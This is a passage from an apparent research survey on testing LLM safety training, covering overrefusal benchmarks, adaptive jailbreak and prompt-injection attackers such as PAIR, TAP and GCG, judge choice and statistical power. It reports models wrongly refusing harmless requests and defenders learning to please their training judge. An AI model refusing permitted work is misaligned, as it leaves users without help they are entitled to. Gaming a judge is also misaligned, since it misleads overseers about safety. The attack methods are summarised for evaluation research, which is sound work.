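Nearly all of these compliance figures come from single prompts, even where the attacks lasted many turns. Miah and colleagues trained on sensitive but harmless dialogues, yet measured overrefusal one prompt at a time, as did Li and colleagues.

Multi-turn attack tests can reward overrefusal. In one conversation recorded by Li and colleagues, the attacker wanted the model to write an insulting explanation of why the president is stupid. The attacker asked what criticisms people commonly make of the current president, and the model refused, saying that such criticism was illegal or harmful. The judge recorded a failed attack, so the false refusal counted in the model's favour.

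Newer benchmarks label harmless turns inside longer conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model, uses 40 multi-turn conversations for each category of harm and counts refusing or steering away from a harmless turn as overrefusal. Each conversation also contains a harmful turn, so the test can show whether a model still helps with harmless requests in a partly harmful conversation, but not whether an honest user can finish a long piece of work. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) applies a similar rule to conversations with images, where refusing a clearly harmless opening question counts as oversensitive even if the user later reveals a dangerous aim.

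*Beyond Over-Refusal* tests conversations that are harmless throughout. Over 20 turns, DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% to 56%, and Qwen2-VL's fell from just under 40% to 27%. But the models received only the current prompt and at most their last four replies. By the twentieth turn, they no longer had the opening description of the scenario, which could have shown that the prompt was harmless. Some of the decline may therefore come from missing context rather than the length of the conversation.

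In ordinary use, a user can explain a request after the model refuses it. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan et al., 2026) introduces CarryOnBench, a benchmark that tests how models respond when the conversation continues. It starts from 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student asking how people impersonate a celebrity online. A simulated user then follows one of many scripted sequences of moves, which include explaining the purpose, rephrasing the request and complaining about the refusal. A checklist of about 18 items per request measures how much of the needed information the model has given. A separate judge scores each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as harmful.

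The 14 models gave between 10.5% and 37.6% of the needed information in their first reply. When the first message included the harmless purpose, they gave between 25% and 72%, so much of the shortfall came from misreading the user and not from lack of knowledge. If the user explained later instead, 13 of the 14 models ended up giving even more than that. The cost in safety varied greatly:

| Model | Needed information: first reply | Needed information: after clarification | Harmful content: first reply | Harmful content: after clarification |
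|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 66.3% | 24.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 74.8% | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

*The last two columns give the share of conversations with a harmful reply, from Zheng and colleagues.*

GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Next ended up about equally informative, but Qwen3-Next produced harmful content in more than twice as many conversations. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 differ in the same way. How much a model helps therefore doesn't determine how much harmful content it produces. Some of the increase in harmful content from the opening reply to the full conversation comes from counting the worst of about four replies instead of one. That can't explain all of it, because four independent replies at Qwen3-Next's opening rate would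 produce harmful content in only about 33% of conversations.

A strict first reply made little lasting difference to safety. Zheng and colleagues found that when users clarified their purpose, the harm score of the worst reply averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the model had begun by refusing or by helping. The user's behavior mattered more. Replies to users who explained their purpose contained 16.4 points more of the needed information than the model's average, while replies to users who complained contained 7.1 points less and were no safer. Honest users who complain may therefore never get the help they need.

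The difficulty is that an attacker can offer the same explanation. Zheng and colleagues' simulated users are honest by design, but the model has only their word for it. The threshold rule shows when a chance to explain should make a model quicker to refuse. Let $r$ be the share of a harmless answer's value that a mistaken refusal destroys, after allowing for honest users who explain and get help. Let $s$ be the share of the harm that a correct refusal prevents, after allowing for attackers who do the same. The model should refuse when

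$$p>\frac{r}{r+sc}.$$

If explaining works equally well for both groups, $r=s$ and the threshold is still $1/(1+c)$. If honest users recover most of the value ($r=0.2$) while attackers usually fail ($s=0.8$), the threshold for $c=9$ drops from 10% to about 2.7%, and the model can refuse sooner with little harm to honest users. Estimating $r$ and $s$ for a trained defender requires running a recovery test and a multi-turn attack on the same model. None of the teams that trained the defenders compared here reports doing both.

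## Whether the tests measure an adaptive adversary

A low attack success rate can mean that the defender is hard to break, or that the attacker was weak, stopped early or looked for the wrong weakness. In most of the comparisons so far, the people who built the defender also chose the attacks, the number of tries and the judge.

### What a convincing test needs

A developer would like to know how often the best possible attack succeeds within a given budget:

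$$\text{ASR}^*(D,B)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(B)}\text{ASR}(D,a),$$

where $D$ is the defender and $\mathcal{A}(B)$ contains every attack that uses at most $B$ messages. Nobody can try them all, so a real test only gives a lower bound on this number. Stored attacks tend to give a loose bound, because whoever wrote them was aiming at a different model.

The attacker should therefore know how the defence works and optimise against it. If the café owner learns that a model has been trained to keep considering a stated aim throughout the conversation, the owner will not mention the review site and will begin with staff training. Replaying a stored dialogue that opens with the original request would not test the model against this change in approach.

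Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks got past jailbreak and prompt-injection defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. The title means that the developer commits to a defence first, and the attacker then chooses an attack with that defence in mind.

Co-trained defenders show a similar gap. AdvGame's Qwen2.5-7B defender gave harmful replies to 4.7% of HarmBench's stored attacks. When Paulus and colleagues aimed new attacks at the same defender, PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of goals, TAP on 10.0% and GCG on 25.3%. GCG produces unreadable text, which AdvGame was not designed to resist. All three attacks still succeeded much less often than they did against the original model, where their success rates were 45.0% to 61.6%.

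Reports of an attack's success rate should also state its budget, such as the number of optimisation steps. Wen and colleagues gave GCG 50 steps, and it succeeded on 43.9% of goals against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Paulus and colleagues ran it on the same model with HarmBench's default settings and got 61.6%. Differences in judging may explain some of the gap, but a reader who saw only the two percentages might think they described different models.

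The test's judge should have had no part in training, because a defender can learn to score well with its training judge without becoming safer. Paulus and colleagues saw signs of this when their training judge scored replies one at a time instead of in pairs. Validation rewards looked better, but the attack success rate on HarmBench's stored attacks tripled to 14.1%. The test also needs harmless conversations to catch overrefusal.

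### Several turns or several tries

Adaptive attackers usually get more messages than the single-turn attacks they are compared with. Part of their advantage may come from the extra tries.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tests AI agents in 21 scenarios involving prompt injection and manipulation. The attacker reads the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach for up to 15 rounds. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% over all 15.

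Repetition alone could produce much of this rise. Fifteen independent tries reach 8.3% if each succeeds about 0.6% of the time, and 19.0% if each succeeds about 1.4% of the time, which are close to the benchmark's first-round rates. But repetition helps less when the weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios. If a 1% first-round rate came entirely from one scenario out of 21, repetition could not raise the overall rate above 5%, and the attacker's adaptation would have to account for the rest of the rise. The results are somewhat concentrated, since attacks in one scenario succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 but only 7% against GPT-5.4, although the two models' overall rates were similar.

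The choice of attacker also affected the results. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, but they also made three times as many attempts.

To separate turns from tries, let $p_i$ be the chance that one fresh message succeeds on goal $i$. With $k$ independent messages for each of $n$ goals, the expected success rate is

$$S_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

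A multi-turn attack that uses $k$ messages has an advantage only if its success rate is higher than $S_k$. The average single-message rate isn't enough to calculate $S_k$, because some goals are much harder than others. In Wen and colleagues' X-Teaming test, for example, 50.7% of individual strategies worked against the untrained model. If strategies succeeded independently at that rate on every goal, at least one of ten would work on 99.9% of goals, but at least one worked on only 94.9%.

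Bullwinkel and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn attackers they had trained from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the single-turn attacker achieved 61.0% of HarmBench's goals with one message, and the multi-turn attacker achieved 88.5% with up to five. If attempts were independent and all goals equally hard, the single-turn attacker would achieve 85% in two separate attempts and 94% in three. So the result doesn't show that a conversation works better than the same number of separate attempts. Extra turns didn't help another attacker, a Llama model whose refusals had been removed. It achieved 14.0% of goals against GPT-4.1 with one message and 13.5% with several turns.

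Paulus and colleagues found that repeated attempts can work well even without feedback. Their trained attacker wrote ten separate prompts for each goal, and at least one succeeded for 55.6% of goals against the original Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR and TAP, which revise their prompts after seeing the replies, reached 45.0% and 48.8%. The attackers and budgets differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either.

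A fair experiment would vary two things separately, namely whether the conversation continues and whether the attacker sees the replies:

| | Attacker doesn't see the replies | Attacker sees the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Every message starts a new conversation | Ten separate prompts from AdvGame's attacker | Jain and colleagues' benchmark, PAIR |
| The conversation continues | Replayed dialogues | X-Teaming |

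No published study seems to have filled all four cells using the same attacker, goals and number of messages. Such a study would help developers decide what to train on. If fresh messages with feedback work as well as conversations, developers should prioritize lowering the failure rate on each message. If conversations work better, the history itself weakens the defender, and the case for training on dialogues is stronger.

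### When the attacker or the judge fails

A long test can also overstate a defender's strength if the attacker stops attacking partway through. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write attacks because ordinary models often refuse to, as GPT-4 did for about 85% of such requests in preliminary tests. The new attacker was trained on single messages. In 30-turn trial runs, it began to drift from its goal after about 15 turns and was thanking the other model for its thoughtful insights by the end.

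For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten rounds and told the attacker to stay on task. The attacker still refused to write an attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each refusal used up a round without testing Gemini.

Four of the 15 conversations ended in a successful attack, three in the first round and one in the second. In the other 11, the models settled into refusing. They may have detected the pressure, or the attacker, which was trained on single messages, may have applied it poorly. With only 15 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 11% to 52%.

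Three models judged each reply on a scale from 1, a flat refusal, to 5, full help. They agreed on all four successes. Most of their disagreements were about whether a refusal was flat or "soft", meaning the reply declined but acknowledged the topic or offered an alternative. Such disagreements hardly affect the attack success rate, but they matter much more for overrefusal, where a judge has to decide whether a reply that declines one thing and helps with another counts as an answer.

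A test can also miss harmful help if the judge reads only part of the conversation. Owiredu-Ashley's judges saw the goal and the current reply but not the earlier replies, so they could miss harmful help that a user had collected across several replies. In their main safety tests, Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues cut answers to 512 tokens before judging them, so a reply that opened with warnings and became harmful only after the cutoff could pass as safe.

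### One defender with three compliance rates

Different teams have published three figures for how many of XSTest's 250 safe prompts Self-RedTeam's Qwen2.5-7B defender answers. Each team also tested the original model, which helps to trace the cause:

| Source of the figures | Original model | Self-RedTeam's defender | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 94.8% | 96.0% | +1.2 |
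| Wen and colleagues | 94.0% | 90.4% | −3.6 |
| Paulus and colleagues | 82.4% | 82.8% | +0.4 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, with the defender's figure copied from Paulus and colleagues | 95.6% | 82.8% | −12.8 |

*DACE* reprints Wen and colleagues' figures, so its 90.4% is not a separate measurement.

The gap between 96.0% and 82.8% comes almost entirely from differences in how the teams measured. Paulus and colleagues also reported a figure for the untrained model that was 12.4 points lower than the one Liu and colleagues reported, and self-play can't have caused that. The most likely reason is that Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and changed the judging instructions. The 12.8-point drop in the last row therefore comes from combining results from two set-ups.

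Wen and colleagues' 90.4% needs a different explanation, since their figure for the original model is within a point of Liu and colleagues'. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as the judge and tested the model that Liu and colleagues had released, whereas Liu and colleagues' 96.0% is an average over three training runs. Liu and colleagues also tell their defender to reason before answering, and the model may behave differently if Wen and colleagues left out that instruction.

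Liu and colleagues report that training cut the attack success rate on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%, but two other teams found no real improvement. Wen and colleagues measured 32.7% before training and 32.3% after, while Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3% both times. These two teams used different judges but the same released model. This suggests that the choice of judge doesn't fully explain the difference from Liu and colleagues' result, and points to the released model or the way the teams prompted it. Both teams did confirm that Self-RedTeam made the model safer on HarmBench, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

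A change measured by one team in one set-up is therefore more trustworthy than a difference between two published percentages. Finding the cause of the remaining disagreement would require running the released model with and without the reasoning instruction and having every judge score the same saved replies.

### What 158 goals can show

Even within one set-up, small differences may be due to chance. If two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ come from independent samples of $n$ goals each, the standard error of their difference is

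$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

In the X-Teaming comparison of co-trained defenders, the attack succeeded on 94.9% of 158 goals against the original model and 89.9% against the Self-RedTeam model. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

| Comparison | Fewer goals reached | Difference in points | Standard errors |
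|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and Self-RedTeam | 8 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Self-RedTeam and MAGIC | 7 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| MAGIC and DACE | 10 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Original model and DACE | 25 | 15.8 | 4.3 |

*Calculated from the rates in DACE, treating each pair as independent samples.*

The improvement from the original model to DACE is very unlikely to be chance, but the ranking of the three defenders is much less certain. Liu and colleagues' own X-Teaming test is even weaker evidence, because it used 50 goals and the fall from 88% to 80% amounts to four goals, or about 1.1 standard errors.

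The samples aren't independent, because every model faced the same 158 goals. This can make the comparison more precise. If Self-RedTeam's training led the model to withstand eight more goals and fail on none that the original model had withstood, the difference would be about 2.9 standard errors. If it led the model to withstand 16 more but fail on the eight that the original had withstood, the difference would be about 1.6. Telling these cases apart requires the result for each goal.

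Without that pairing, a test would need about 440 goals per model, more than the 400 text behaviours in HarmBench, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 94.9% to 89.9%.

Testing on more goals measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs, so the result can still be a poor guide to the training method. For AdvGRPO's full method, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across three runs. With 2,000 prompts, the number Wen and colleagues used from that benchmark, sampling error would be only about 0.9 points.

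### A test that all five views could accept

Supporters of the five views disagree about how to train a model, but they could agree on how to test one. A shared protocol might look like this:

1. The developers freeze the whole system, including any guard. They give the attackers a copy to practise on and a description of the training, and hold back the goals for the final test.
2. Every attacker gets 60 messages per goal and spends them in three ways: on separate messages without feedback, on separate messages with feedback, and on three 20-turn conversations. The testers report how the success rate grows with the number of messages.
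3. The testers first check that each attacker can break the original model. They replace any message in which the attacker refuses or drops its goal, so that the defender gets no credit for it.
4. At least two judges that played no part in training read the full conversation and the full reply. People settle the disagreements.
5. Each harmful goal has a harmless counterpart on the same subject, with conversations of the same length. The simulated honest user can explain a request after a refusal.
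6. The original model and all the defenders face the same test, with at least 400 goals and three training runs per method. The testers publish the result for each goal, and test systems that have a guard both with and without it.

The attacks would take up to 72,000 messages for each trained model, not counting the harmless conversations. That is less than a third of the roughly 228,000 attempts that Akhondzadeh and colleagues made in a single round of training.
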